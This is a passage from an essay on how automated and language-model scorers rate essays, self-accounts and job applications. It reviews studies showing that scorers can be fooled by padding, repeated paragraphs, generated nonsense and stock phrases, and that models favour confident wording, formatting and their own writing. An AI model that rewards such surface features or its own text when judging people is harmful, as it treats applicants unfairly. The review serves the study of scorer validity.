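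(0.24 − 0.5 × 0.3) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.3²)) ≈ 0.11

More than half of the original correlation is gone. The remaining 0.11 could reflect teamwork or aspects of writing that the test missed.

If ratings predict performance because they reflect writing skill, whether that is a problem depends on the job. Air Force trainees write papers and have to learn military writing formats, so it is legitimate to favor applicants who write well. For a warehouse job, it would be hard to justify rejecting a potentially good colleague over an awkward paragraph, even if good writers perform slightly better on average.

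Supervisors' ratings create a different problem, because supervisors may respond to the same qualities as the model. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, cite a large body of research showing that subjective performance ratings are often too lenient and cluster near the middle of the scale. Leniency that is equal for everyone doesn't affect a correlation, but a supervisor who is more lenient toward articulate employees does. If supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.4 with fluency, the model's ratings correlate at 0.5 with it, and they have nothing else in common, the two sets of ratings will still correlate at

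0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

This correlation matches the uncorrected figure for ability tests, even though the model's ratings contain no information about how well anyone works. The usual correction for unreliable supervisor ratings would inflate the correlation further, to 0.28. It assumes that the errors in those ratings are random, but here they produce the entire correlation.

Outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as productivity records and fitness tests, are less vulnerable to this bias. Turnover is another such outcome, although people leave jobs for many reasons besides performing badly. The Air Force study is stronger than most in this respect because its text scores predicted exam and physical test results in addition to instructors' and peers' rankings.

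Even if an outcome is unbiased, an employer needs to measure others as well to learn which quality the ratings capture. Ratings of leadership should predict performance in leadership exercises better than they predict fitness or tidy dormitories. In the Air Force study, Campion and colleagues reported similar results for academic work, leadership, fitness and inspections. This suggests that the text scores captured something general, such as diligence or previous service, so the predictions don't justify labeling the scores "leadership."

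## Length, spelling and writing quality: the lesson of automated essay scoring

Software has graded student essays since the 1960s, and critics have long argued that it rewards features that tend to accompany good writing, such as length, instead of good writing itself. Research on essay scoring shows what happens when software learns to imitate human readers, and several of the experiments apply directly to ratings of people. Unlike a teamwork rating, though, an essay grade should measure how well someone writes.

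### Countable stand-ins

Ellis Page, who built the first automated essay scoring system, Project Essay Grade, coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin was an intrinsic quality that graders care about, such as apt choice of words. A prox was something a computer could count in the hope of approximating a trin. Page's example, which Perelman (2020) quotes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, was the proportion of words that don't appear on a list of common words. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as using linear regression to predict human graders' scores from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation.

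A regression like this gives weight to any feature that correlates with high scores, whether or not it is a reason for them. Perelman compares a prox to a large home library, whose owner is probably well read, although anyone can buy books by the shelf-foot.

Later systems used more complex features. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for applicants to American graduate schools, began using one called e-rater in 1999. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) explain in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* that it could extract 50 to 60 features from an essay and usually kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted human scores. It counted phrases such as "in conclusion" as signs of organization, and measured content by how closely the vocabulary resembled that of essays people had already scored.

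*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) introduced a second version of e-rater with a smaller set of features. According to Perelman's critique, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, this version measured organization by the number of units such as main points and conclusions, which in practice were usually paragraphs, and development by the average number of words in each unit. Multiplying the two gives the length of the essay. For example, five paragraphs averaging 80 words make 400 words. ETS researchers later found that they could replace both measures with a word count.

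According to Powers and colleagues, the first version of e-rater did not use essay length as a feature. But a scorer can reward length without having a feature for it. This is also a risk with language models, because their developers don't choose the features at all.

### Essays written to fool the software

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, human readers agreed with one another within one point on 92 percent of these essays, while e-rater agreed with the readers that closely on only 65 percent. In the study from 2000, which used ordinary GRE essays, the readers had agreed with one another on 99 percent and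 e-rater had agreed with them on 94 percent. The high agreement on ordinary essays had therefore given little sign of how far e-rater and the readers could diverge.

The specialists found it easier to push scores up than down. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs received the highest score of 6 from e-rater and very low scores from people. Others received a 6 by using key phrases from the question, though they merely agreed with an argument they should have analyzed. Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored lower than they deserved. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in a later summary of the study that ETS responded by adding flags that send repetitive essays to human readers. These flags stop a known trick but don't change how other essays are scored.

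Perelman went further and, with three undergraduates, built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into pages of pompous nonsense. Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to a paid practice site for the GRE, and e-rater gave all of them at least a 4 out of 6. Sixteen received a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit of 1,000. Perelman had produced the longer essays by shuffling together paragraphs from two texts.

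ETS researchers then developed a detector for BABEL's essays. Perelman objected that nobody could use the program during an exam, while any student can pad an essay and memorize long words. His objection is fair, but BABEL inflated several features at once and to an extreme degree, so its scores don't show how much a real student would gain by using a few fancier words. When ETS researchers replaced 5 percent of the words in essays with longer and rarer ones, the scores rose only modestly.

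The influence of length also depends on the task. Perelman combined data from several writing assessments and found that length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. Perelman argues that this is because students who have to write at once about an unfamiliar topic differ mainly in how much they produce. But the assessments also differed in their students and questions, and any word limit on the slower tasks would have weakened the link between length and score by making the essays similar in length.

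Someone writing a self-account knows the subject, so length should matter less than in a 25-minute essay. An employer can reduce its influence further by asking everyone for 90 to 110 words. Setting a word range doesn't reduce the influence of other aspects of style, and may increase it.

Neural-network scorers, which learn their own features from examples, have similar weaknesses. Singla and Shah (2020) found that adding unrelated material, even enough to change a quarter of an essay, did not lower the scores that leading models of the time gave it, and on average raised them. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a scorer built by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's chatbots, and found that pasting the same text in twice inflated its scores. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*,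 give the average gain as 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. One likely reason is that students almost never repeat a whole essay in one document, so a model trained on real essays has no examples of readers penalizing the repetition.

### What agreement with readers left unanswered

Testing companies defended automated scoring mainly by arguing that their software agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another. Powers and colleagues (2000) review research from 1997 in which scores from Page's system correlated at 0.72 with human readers' scores on essays by prospective teachers, compared with 0.65 between pairs of human readers.

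This defense, like any argument from agreement between raters of the same text, fails if both are responding to something irrelevant. Perelman quotes a remark by Attali and Burstein, researchers at ETS, that a scorer that considers only length can agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another, but is clearly not valid. The teachers' council added that people may agree with software partly because testing companies train them to score like it, for example by telling them to ignore whether an essay's claims are accurate. In an overview of automated scoring, ETS acknowledged that researchers know little about what goes on in a human rater's mind, which could undermine confidence in software that imitates the ratings.

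Powers and colleagues (2000) therefore looked for evidence from outside the exam. They had GRE practice essays from about 900 students and two pieces of writing from each student's college courses, which trained readers graded. The combined scores of two human readers on the GRE essays correlated with these grades at 0.38, compared with 0.31 for a single reader and 0.24 for e-rater. So e-rater's scores reflected some of the skill students showed in their coursework, but less than human scores did.

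Some of that difference may come from a shared taste in writing, because trained essay readers produced both the human scores and the coursework grades. When the researchers instead used the grades that the students' professors had originally given the same coursework, the correlations were lower and much closer together, at 0.16 for two readers and 0.12 for e-rater. E-rater was also at somewhat of a disadvantage because it was trained on fewer essays than usual.

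Large language models have not made agreement with human raters a more dependable argument for automated scoring. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of essay scoring, most of which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Reported agreement with human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 on quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. An employer can't assume that a model that agrees with people on one kind of text will agree with them on another.

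### Do language models reward length?

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared how human and model scores relate to essay length in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. Their largest dataset, ASAP 2.0, contains 24,728 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one human score from 1 to 6. The correlation with word count was 0.71 for human scores and 0.47 for zero-shot ratings by Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the study's five open models. Kucia and colleagues conclude that the model followed the rubric more strictly and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality.

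The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. Students who write more may also develop their arguments better, in which case a good rater's scores should correlate with length. A less accurate rater's scores would correlate less with length simply because random error weakens every correlation. The model's agreement with the human scores was 0.60, and because the two sets of scores had nearly the same average and spread, their correlation must also have been about 0.60. A program that only counted words would have matched the human scores better, with a correlation of 0.71. Attali and Burstein's warning about length therefore still applies to datasets researchers use today.

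The model and the human readers did share more than a response to length. Assuming that all three correlations describe the same set of ratings, the correlation between model and human scores after removing what both share with word count is

(0.60 − 0.71 × 0.47) / √((1 − 0.71²)(1 − 0.47²)) ≈ 0.43

The remaining agreement could come from the quality of the arguments, but spelling, grammar and vocabulary could contribute to it as well.

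In the study's other datasets, model scores correlated with length at least as strongly as human scores did. In ELLIPSE, a dataset of essays by English learners, the correlation was 0.33 for the model and 0.18 for people. In a third dataset, the two correlations were almost equal (0.39 and 0.37). The study therefore shows no general rule about whether model or human scores depend more on length.

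ELLIPSE also has separate scores for different aspects of writing. With a short prompt that only named the criteria, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. The researchers suggest that human raters adjust their expectations for learners, while the prompt included no information about the writers. An employer whose rubric mentions clear communication might get similarly harsh scores for grammatical mistakes, which would particularly affect people writing in a second language.

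### Padding and completeness

A correlation between scores and length doesn't show whether a rater rewards useful detail or padding. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the two separately, using pairs of synthetic chatbot answers rather than self-accounts. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing of substance, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was cut short.

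Soumik measured bias toward padding as the share of pairs in which a model preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The result was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12, a difference of only six pairs out of 50. All five models chose the complete answer over the truncated one in at least 88 percent of pairs.

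So a model that recognizes a complete answer may still reward padding. The completeness test was fairly easy, since a mechanically truncated answer is likely to look unfinished. A harder and more relevant test would remove a single informative detail, such as the result of the applicant's conversation with her colleague, without making the account read less smoothly.

These results also conflict somewhat with those of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no preference for longer answers in the 21 models they tested. The size of the bias seems to depend on the model and on how researchers lengthen the text, so results for one model and one kind of padding may not hold for others.

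Formatting had a larger effect than padding in Soumik's study. Four of the five models strongly favored answers with headings, bold type or similar features over plain prose with the same content, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76. Two human annotators compared 30 of these pairs and chose the formatted version only 57 percent of the time on average. Employers can avoid this problem by removing formatting before a model reads an account. But the models in the study chose between two answers, and they may respond less to formatting and padding when they rate one text at a time.

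### A scorer designed to ignore writing quality

Walsh and Ivan studied short written answers to a test of personal and professional skills, which makes their experiments more relevant to self-accounts than most work on essays. Students read or watched a scenario, such as two friends clashing over the schedule for a group project they lead together, and wrote an average of 54 words in answer to a question about how to handle it. These answers are still not self-accounts, because the students said what someone should do in a hypothetical situation rather than what they had done themselves.

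The scoring system uses models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series to check answers for features related to the skill being rated, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression then combines the features into a score from 1 to 5, with weights learned from human ratings. The developers built the system with 26,571 answers from 910 students and intended it to ignore spelling, grammar and organization.

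To test whether it did ignore them, Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers from 318 students in various ways and scored them again. They chose answers from across the score range, with about as many weak ones as strong ones. The table gives their main results. It uses the paired version of *d*, which compares each altered answer with its own original.

| Change to the answers | Mean score | Paired *d* |
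|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer pasted in twice | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added a summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added a stock phrase | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 10 percent of characters | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| Random errors in 30 percent of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40 percent of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
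| Rewritten at about a grade 3 reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at about a grade 13 reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77 percent longer without changing the average score. Duplicating an answer, which had worked so well on the DeBERTa scorer, lowered the average slightly. But adding one stock sentence that promised to be respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental raised scores by 0.17 points on average. The standard deviation also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, so weak answers probably gained more than strong ones. A coaching company could teach many such phrases, and several together might raise scores further.

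With random errors in 30 percent of characters, only about one five-letter word in six would survive intact, yet scores fell by just 0.13 points. Walsh and Ivan regard random errors as a worst case because they lack the patterns that make human misspellings easier to decipher. Random errors are harder to read, but human misspellings can also reveal something about the writer's schooling or dialect, and a model that reads past random errors could still respond to those clues. The experiments also didn't introduce grammatical mistakes, so they don't show whether the system penalizes them.

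Reading level had a small but fairly steady effect on scores. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers with simpler or more complex words and sentences while trying to preserve their meaning. They measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. They emphasize that versions up to about six grades apart received nearly the same scores. Over the full range, from grade 3 to grade 13, the average score rose from 2.89 to 3.22, or about 0.29 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed, a cutoff that passed 20 percent of the most complex versions would pass only about 13 percent of the simplest.

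Few applicants for the same job differ by ten grades in how they write, so the usual effect would be smaller. Some of the difference may also be legitimate, because the rewriting may have removed useful details. The simplest versions averaged 42 words, compared with 54 for the originals and 49 for the most complex versions. But length can't explain the whole difference, because the most complex versions scored higher than the originals despite being shorter.

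The system responds to the question asked, as Walsh and Ivan infer from the low scores for off-topic answers, but not completely. An answer paired with a different question on the same skill kept about two-thirds of its points above the minimum of 1, which suggests that a memorized answer about collaboration could do fairly well on many collaboration questions. Answers paired with a question on a different skill, which the system scores using entirely different features, still kept about a third of those points. General fluency could explain some of this, but so could the way the regression treats answers with few of the features being scored.

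The experiments are good evidence that this system gives little weight to the aspects of writing they varied. They suggest a low weight on fluency in the two-ingredient equation. The researchers could not estimate the weight on performance because they had no outside criterion, such as ratings by the students' teammates. A student who knows that good collaborators consult the group may not do so. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test, and they studied only this one system. An employer who asks a chatbot for a rating would be using a different design and should not expect the same results.

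Older research that Walsh and Ivan cite found that human raters gave noticeably different scores to texts with and without spelling errors. A scorer that rightly ignores spelling will therefore agree less with such raters.

### Is writing quality noise?

Walsh and Ivan count writing quality as irrelevant to the skills in their test. That is easy to accept for spelling, since software can correct most mistakes, but harder to accept for organization. A person who explains a conflict in an order that others can follow may have understood what caused it, and some jobs require clear explanations. An employer who needs someone to explain things clearly can rate that skill separately, since including it in a teamwork score hides how much it contributed.

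A different argument for keeping writing quality in the score is that it reflects general ability. The best evidence comes from *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025), which analyzed essays by British children born in a single week of 1958. At age 11, the children wrote about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. These essays are short and personal, like self-accounts, but they don't count as self-accounts here because they describe an imagined future.

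Wolfram used a language model to convert each essay into numerical representations, added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability and errors, and trained an ensemble of statistical models to predict the children's outcomes. Among children whose data were not used in training, the essays explained 57 percent of the variance in cognitive ability at age 11. Teachers' assessments explained 62 percent, and genetic data explained 15 percent. The essays also explained 26 percent of the variance in the level of education people had reached by age 33, compared with 29 percent for the teachers' assessments.

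The full set of text measures often explained more than five to ten times as much variation as essay length alone. Lexical diversity, or how varied a writer's vocabulary is, was the most consistently useful of the simpler measures. The language model's representations contained nearly all of the predictive information, but they mix style with content. A child who imagines being at university or working as a doctor reveals something about ability and family expectations whatever the writing style, so the result can't be credited to writing quality alone.

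Ability matters to employers because it predicts job performance. If essays explain 57 percent of the variance in ability, predictions from them correlate with it at √0.57, or about 0.75. Ability tests correlate with job performance at about 0.20 before correction. A score that related to performance only through ability would then correlate with performance at

0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15

The true figure for applicants would probably be lower, because they differ less in ability than a whole generation of children and because a general-purpose model without Wolfram's training data would detect ability less well. A "teamwork" score could still predict performance a little if it picked up only ability.

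Wolfram's results are much weaker for other qualities, which are closer to what employers usually want to learn from a self-account. The essays explained 8 percent of the variance in motivation at school and 3 percent in internalizing behavior, such as anxiety and withdrawal. They explained more than 10 percent for agreeableness and openness, even though these were measured 39 years later, at age 50. If a short text reveals much more about ability than about motivation, a model asked to rate motivation may partly rate ability instead.

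Removing the influence of vocabulary and sentence structure, as Walsh and Ivan's system largely does, should make a teamwork score a purer measure of teamwork. But it may also remove some information about ability, which would make the score worse at predicting who will do the job well. An employer who wants to select for ability can measure it more directly with a test and use the self-account to assess something else. If the employer already gives such a test, a score that rewards sophisticated writing partly counts the same ability twice. This overlap isn't inevitable, because the category counts in the Air Force study were almost unrelated to verbal test scores.

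Writing also reflects upbringing. In Wolfram's data, parents' education alone explained 12 percent of the variance in the children's eventual education, and a broader set of family characteristics explained 18 percent. Some of what the essays predicted may have come from the same advantages. Wolfram notes that successful prediction doesn't show why the essays predict, and the study was not designed to separate a child's ability from the effects of home and school on the child's writing.

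The children also wrote in 1969, without spelling checkers or chatbots. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) notes that AI tools now help people generate ideas, draft text and revise sentences, which challenges existing scoring systems. A varied vocabulary is weaker evidence of an applicant's ability if a chatbot may have supplied it.

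## Confident phrasing and AI rewriting

An applicant can write that a checklist stopped the complaints at work, or that she thinks it probably helped. She can also submit a chatbot's rewrite of her draft. If the events she describes stay the same, any change in her score must come from the wording.

### Hedged answers to interview questions

Hedges are expressions that soften a claim, such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of". For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, researchers prepared a competent answer to each of 100 common interview questions. They had GPT-4o add hedges and checked by hand that the information stayed the same. Seven models then rated hedged and confident candidates in simulated ten-question interviews, with 20 interviews per style for each model.

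Hedged answers averaged 2.610 on the five-point scale and confident ones averaged 3.276. All seven models rated the confident style higher. The paper reports that hedged answers scored 25.6 percent lower, but that figure is the gap divided by the hedged average. Hedged answers scored about 20 percent lower than confident ones. Even that percentage depends on where the scale starts, and it would be 29 percent if the same ratings ran from 0 to 4. The difference is clearer in points: hedging lowered scores by about two-thirds of a point.

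The models also gave reasons for their hiring decisions, citing missing detail in 60 of the 66 hedged interviews and 53 of the 66 confident ones. According to the paper, these similar counts suggest that style, rather than detail, caused the difference in ratings. If so, a hedging applicant who followed the model's feedback and added detail would not be fixing what lowered their rating.

Part of the penalty for hedging may come from the prompt, which asked the models to consider clarity. An answer full of "it seems" and "sort of" is arguably less clear. The hedged answers may also have sounded unnatural, because GPT-4o added doubt to sentences that had expressed none.

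### Single ratings and direct comparisons

Unnatural test sentences can create a hedging penalty where there would otherwise be none. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) had GPT-4o mini check short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) against a reference answer. In a pilot, the model accepted 19 of 20 correct answers when they were assertive but only 12 of 20 when hedged. Some of the Hindi sentences were awkward or ambiguous. After the researchers repaired the sentences and expanded the test to 5,120 answers, the model accepted 99.8 percent of the correct assertive answers and 99.9 percent of the correct hedged ones.

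The penalty persisted when the model compared two correct answers side by side. Ties were allowed, but it chose the assertive answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and never chose the hedged one. But when a correct hedged answer was paired with a wrong assertive one, the model picked the wrong answer in only two of 1,280 pairs.

These results don't refute the interview study. Style could have little effect on the single ratings because they used a reference answer and allowed only two verdicts, whereas nobody has a reference answer for teamwork. The results also come from just one small model. Still, they give employers a reason to have a model rate accounts one at a time instead of ranking them against each other.

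### Confident and cautious research papers

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, also found a preference for confident writing when models rated texts one at a time. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, producing a more confident and a more cautious version of each. In a separate comparison, it rewrote them with vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native or non-native writers of English. Six models reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. Research papers are not self-accounts, but the reviewing models were newer than those in most of the hiring studies.

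The table shows how often each version of a paper scored higher than its counterpart. The remaining papers were ties.

| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Native style higher | Non-native style higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
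| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

All six preferences for the confident version were statistically significant, while none of the differences between native and non-native style were. At the conference's approximate acceptance threshold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21 percent of the papers only in their confident version and 3 percent only in their cautious version. Its average scores for the two versions differed by 0.4 points, slightly less than the standard deviation of its scores across repeated reviews of the same paper, but averaging repeated reviews would not remove the preference for confidence.

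Hedges affected ratings more than emphatic words such as "clearly" did. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models rated the cautious versions below the originals, but only two rated the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three models tested this way. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect, which was significant for only one of the three models.

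A rate of 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words means only one or two hedges in a 100-word account. Job candidates may well hedge more than that when they speak, although researchers count hedges in different ways. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* cites a study of interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, so women used about one more hedge than men in every 560 words. At those rates, a penalty for hedging would hurt individuals who hedge a lot but create only a small average gap between women and men.

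The small effect of native style is only partly reassuring. Both versions were grammatical and good enough to publish, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat writers who make mistakes in English. The models could evidently detect the difference, though. When the researchers told them to give substantial weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as it scored the non-native version higher.

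Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored confident wording more consistently than any other model, and it also agreed most closely with human reviewers. Its agreement score was 0.882, compared with 0.835 between the human reviewers themselves. An organization that chose its model by agreement with people would therefore have chosen the one with the most consistent preference for confident wording.

### When a hedge is honest

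Hedges can change a text's meaning as well as its style. For example, "the method may improve accuracy" makes a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy." An automated check of factual consistency with the original papers scored the confident versions 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. Removing the hedges and emphatic words raised the cautious versions to 0.935, so these expressions explain part of the gap.

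If an applicant writes "I think there were about six complaints a week" in a self-account, she is telling the reader that she doesn't remember exactly. "I think the checklist is why they stopped" may be the most accurate thing she can say, since the complaints could have stopped for another reason. An applicant who states the cause as a fact sounds more effective but may just be less careful.

A reader can reasonably give a hedged statement less weight as evidence. If, for example, 90 percent of the unhedged statements in applicants' accounts are true but only 70 percent of the hedged ones are, an applicant who thinks the complaints stopped should get somewhat less credit for that result than one who is sure. But she should still get full credit for raising the problem in private if she says so without hedging. A model that lowers its whole rating because of one "I think" treats doubt about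 one fact as a weakness in teamwork.

Discounting hedged statements is harder to justify if people hedge out of habit. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* cites evidence that women hedge more than men even after controlling for confidence and expertise. Habitual hedges reveal little about what the writer knows. Similarly, women's lower self-ratings sometimes reflect a harsher standard rather than worse performance. A reader with only one paragraph usually can't tell habitual hedges from real doubt.

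Rewriting experiments can show that hedges change scores, but not whether the change is justified. Researchers would also need to know whether people who hedge more perform worse or make less accurate claims. They could find out by collecting accounts of events that someone else had recorded. Until then, an employer who penalizes hedging risks favoring applicants who claim more certainty than they have.

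### Do models prefer their own writing?

A chatbot that removes an applicant's hedges may also rewrite the rest of her account in its own style. This could give her an extra advantage if the employer uses the same model, because models may rate their own text above equivalent text from people or other models, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Each résumé opened with a summary of the person's experience and skills, averaging 71 words. They removed the summary and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The same model then read only the two summaries and chose the stronger one. These summaries are about as short as many self-accounts, but they list qualifications rather than describe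 a specific event.

Xu and colleagues measured self-preference as the percentage of pairs in which a model chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the human one. After controlling for length, tone and other features of the text, they found a self-preference of 67 to 82 percentage points in six of the nine models. GPT-4o had the highest, at 82 points, meaning it would choose its own summary in about 91 percent of pairs. The effect was much weaker in small models, at 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B, and the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B showed none.

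The models' summaries may have been better, and counts of words and tone control only crudely for quality. Xu and colleagues therefore had 18 people compare 30 pairs of summaries each. When people preferred the human summary, the three models in this test still tended to choose their own. The models' summaries might also have included useful facts that the human ones left out. When the researchers had models revise the human summaries instead of writing new ones, self-preference in the same six models fell, but only to between 47 and 69 percent.

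Comparisons between models suggest that much of this is a preference for AI writing in general. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 18 percentage points after controls, while DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to GPT-4o's by 12 points. The differences between models were all much smaller than those between models and people. The study can't fully separate a model's preference for AI writing from a preference for its own, because every pair included the judging model's own summary and none compared a human summary with another model's. Applicants may gain from using almost any capable chatbot, even if the employer uses a different one.

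### Shortlists and attempts to fix them

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with a summary written by a person and once with one written by the judging model, and the model chose four of the ten résumés for interviews. They report that candidates who used the judging model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in sales and accounting. But their chart shows these differences in percentage points, so the relative advantage was larger than 23 to 60 percent. A difference of 60 points means that résumés with the model's own summaries took at least four-fifths of the places.

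Applicants in a real competition might get a smaller advantage. The model in the simulation often had to choose between two versions of the same candidate, and direct comparisons can magnify a small preference for one style. The advantage also depends on how many other applicants use AI, and it would disappear if everyone used the same model equally well.

The researchers tried two ways to reduce self-preference. First, they told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written each summary. Then they combined each model's vote with those of two small Llama models that showed little self-preference.

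| Model | Original self-preference | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Voting appears to work better, but some of the improvement may come from added noise. If the two small models voted at random, they would both oppose the large model and outvote it a quarter of the time. The panel's decision would match the large model's vote the other three-quarters of the time, so any preference the large model had would shrink to 0.75 − 0.25, or half its original size. GPT-4o's self-preference would fall from 82 to 41 percent, but its ability to favor the better candidate would also halve. The actual reductions in self-preference were larger, so noise alone may not explain them. An employer who uses such a panel should still check that it can recognize good candidates.

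### Letters that stopped predicting performance

AI writing can also make applications less informative to the people judging them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. Each application included a short letter, which averaged 89 words before ChatGPT's release. The letters were offers to do a particular job rather than self-accounts. A language model scored about 1.6 million of them, mainly on how closely they were tailored to the job advertisement.

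Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than average increased a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the equivalent price cut was only $14.85. Employers had good reason to pay less attention to the letters. In the earlier period, hired workers whose letters were one standard deviation better were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job and receive five stars, but that relationship had disappeared by the later period.

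Galdin and Silbert argue that a good application letter was a sign of effort. It did little to prove programming skill, since workers had spent less than a minute and a half on the average application. But workers who spent longer wrote more tailored letters and were also more likely to do the job well. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because good candidates are more willing or able to produce it. After ChatGPT, the time workers spent on an application still predicted how well they did the job, but employers could no longer infer that time from the letters. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

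Galdin and Silbert also simulated hiring if employers could learn nothing about ability from letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The researchers used an economic model based on data from before ChatGPT and did not observe this shift in actual hiring.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it introduced the AI tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by comparing keywords in the letter and the advertisement. The correlation between tailoring and whether an employer contacted the applicant fell by 52 percent. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which could make it harder for newcomers to get hired. But the researchers found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay in the first five months. Completion rates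 may be too crude to show whether employers were choosing less able workers.

The platform's records are also unusually direct evidence of how many applicants use AI. Cui and colleagues found that workers wrote 17 percent of letters with the tool and that 65 percent of those with access tried it at least once. These figures are from 2023 and exclude letters written with ChatGPT or other outside tools, so actual use was probably higher. Evidence for ordinary job applications is weaker. Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It's making companies — and job seekers — miserable* cites an estimate that a third of ChatGPT users have used it to help with a job search. The estimate doesn't measure what share of applicants use AI or how many let it write their answers.

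In two field experiments on cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. A working paper by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues on the same research adds that AI reduced grammatical errors but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. A model might rate the letters differently than the recruiters did, because models sometimes give slightly higher scores to text written at a higher reading level.

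### When everyone's account is polished

Polishing everyone's writing could make scores fairer or nearly useless, depending on what the AI changes. In the two-ingredient example, a score has a weight of 0.5 on performance and 0.7 on fluency, and random error contributes 0.26 to its variance. If AI changes the two weights to *a* and *b* but leaves the error alone, the correlation between score and performance becomes

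*a* / √(*a*² + *b*² + 0.26)

The table shows three possibilities. The numbers are illustrative.

| Use of AI | Performance (*a*) | Fluency (*b*) | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| It evens out everyone's wording | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| It evens out everyone's wording and content | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

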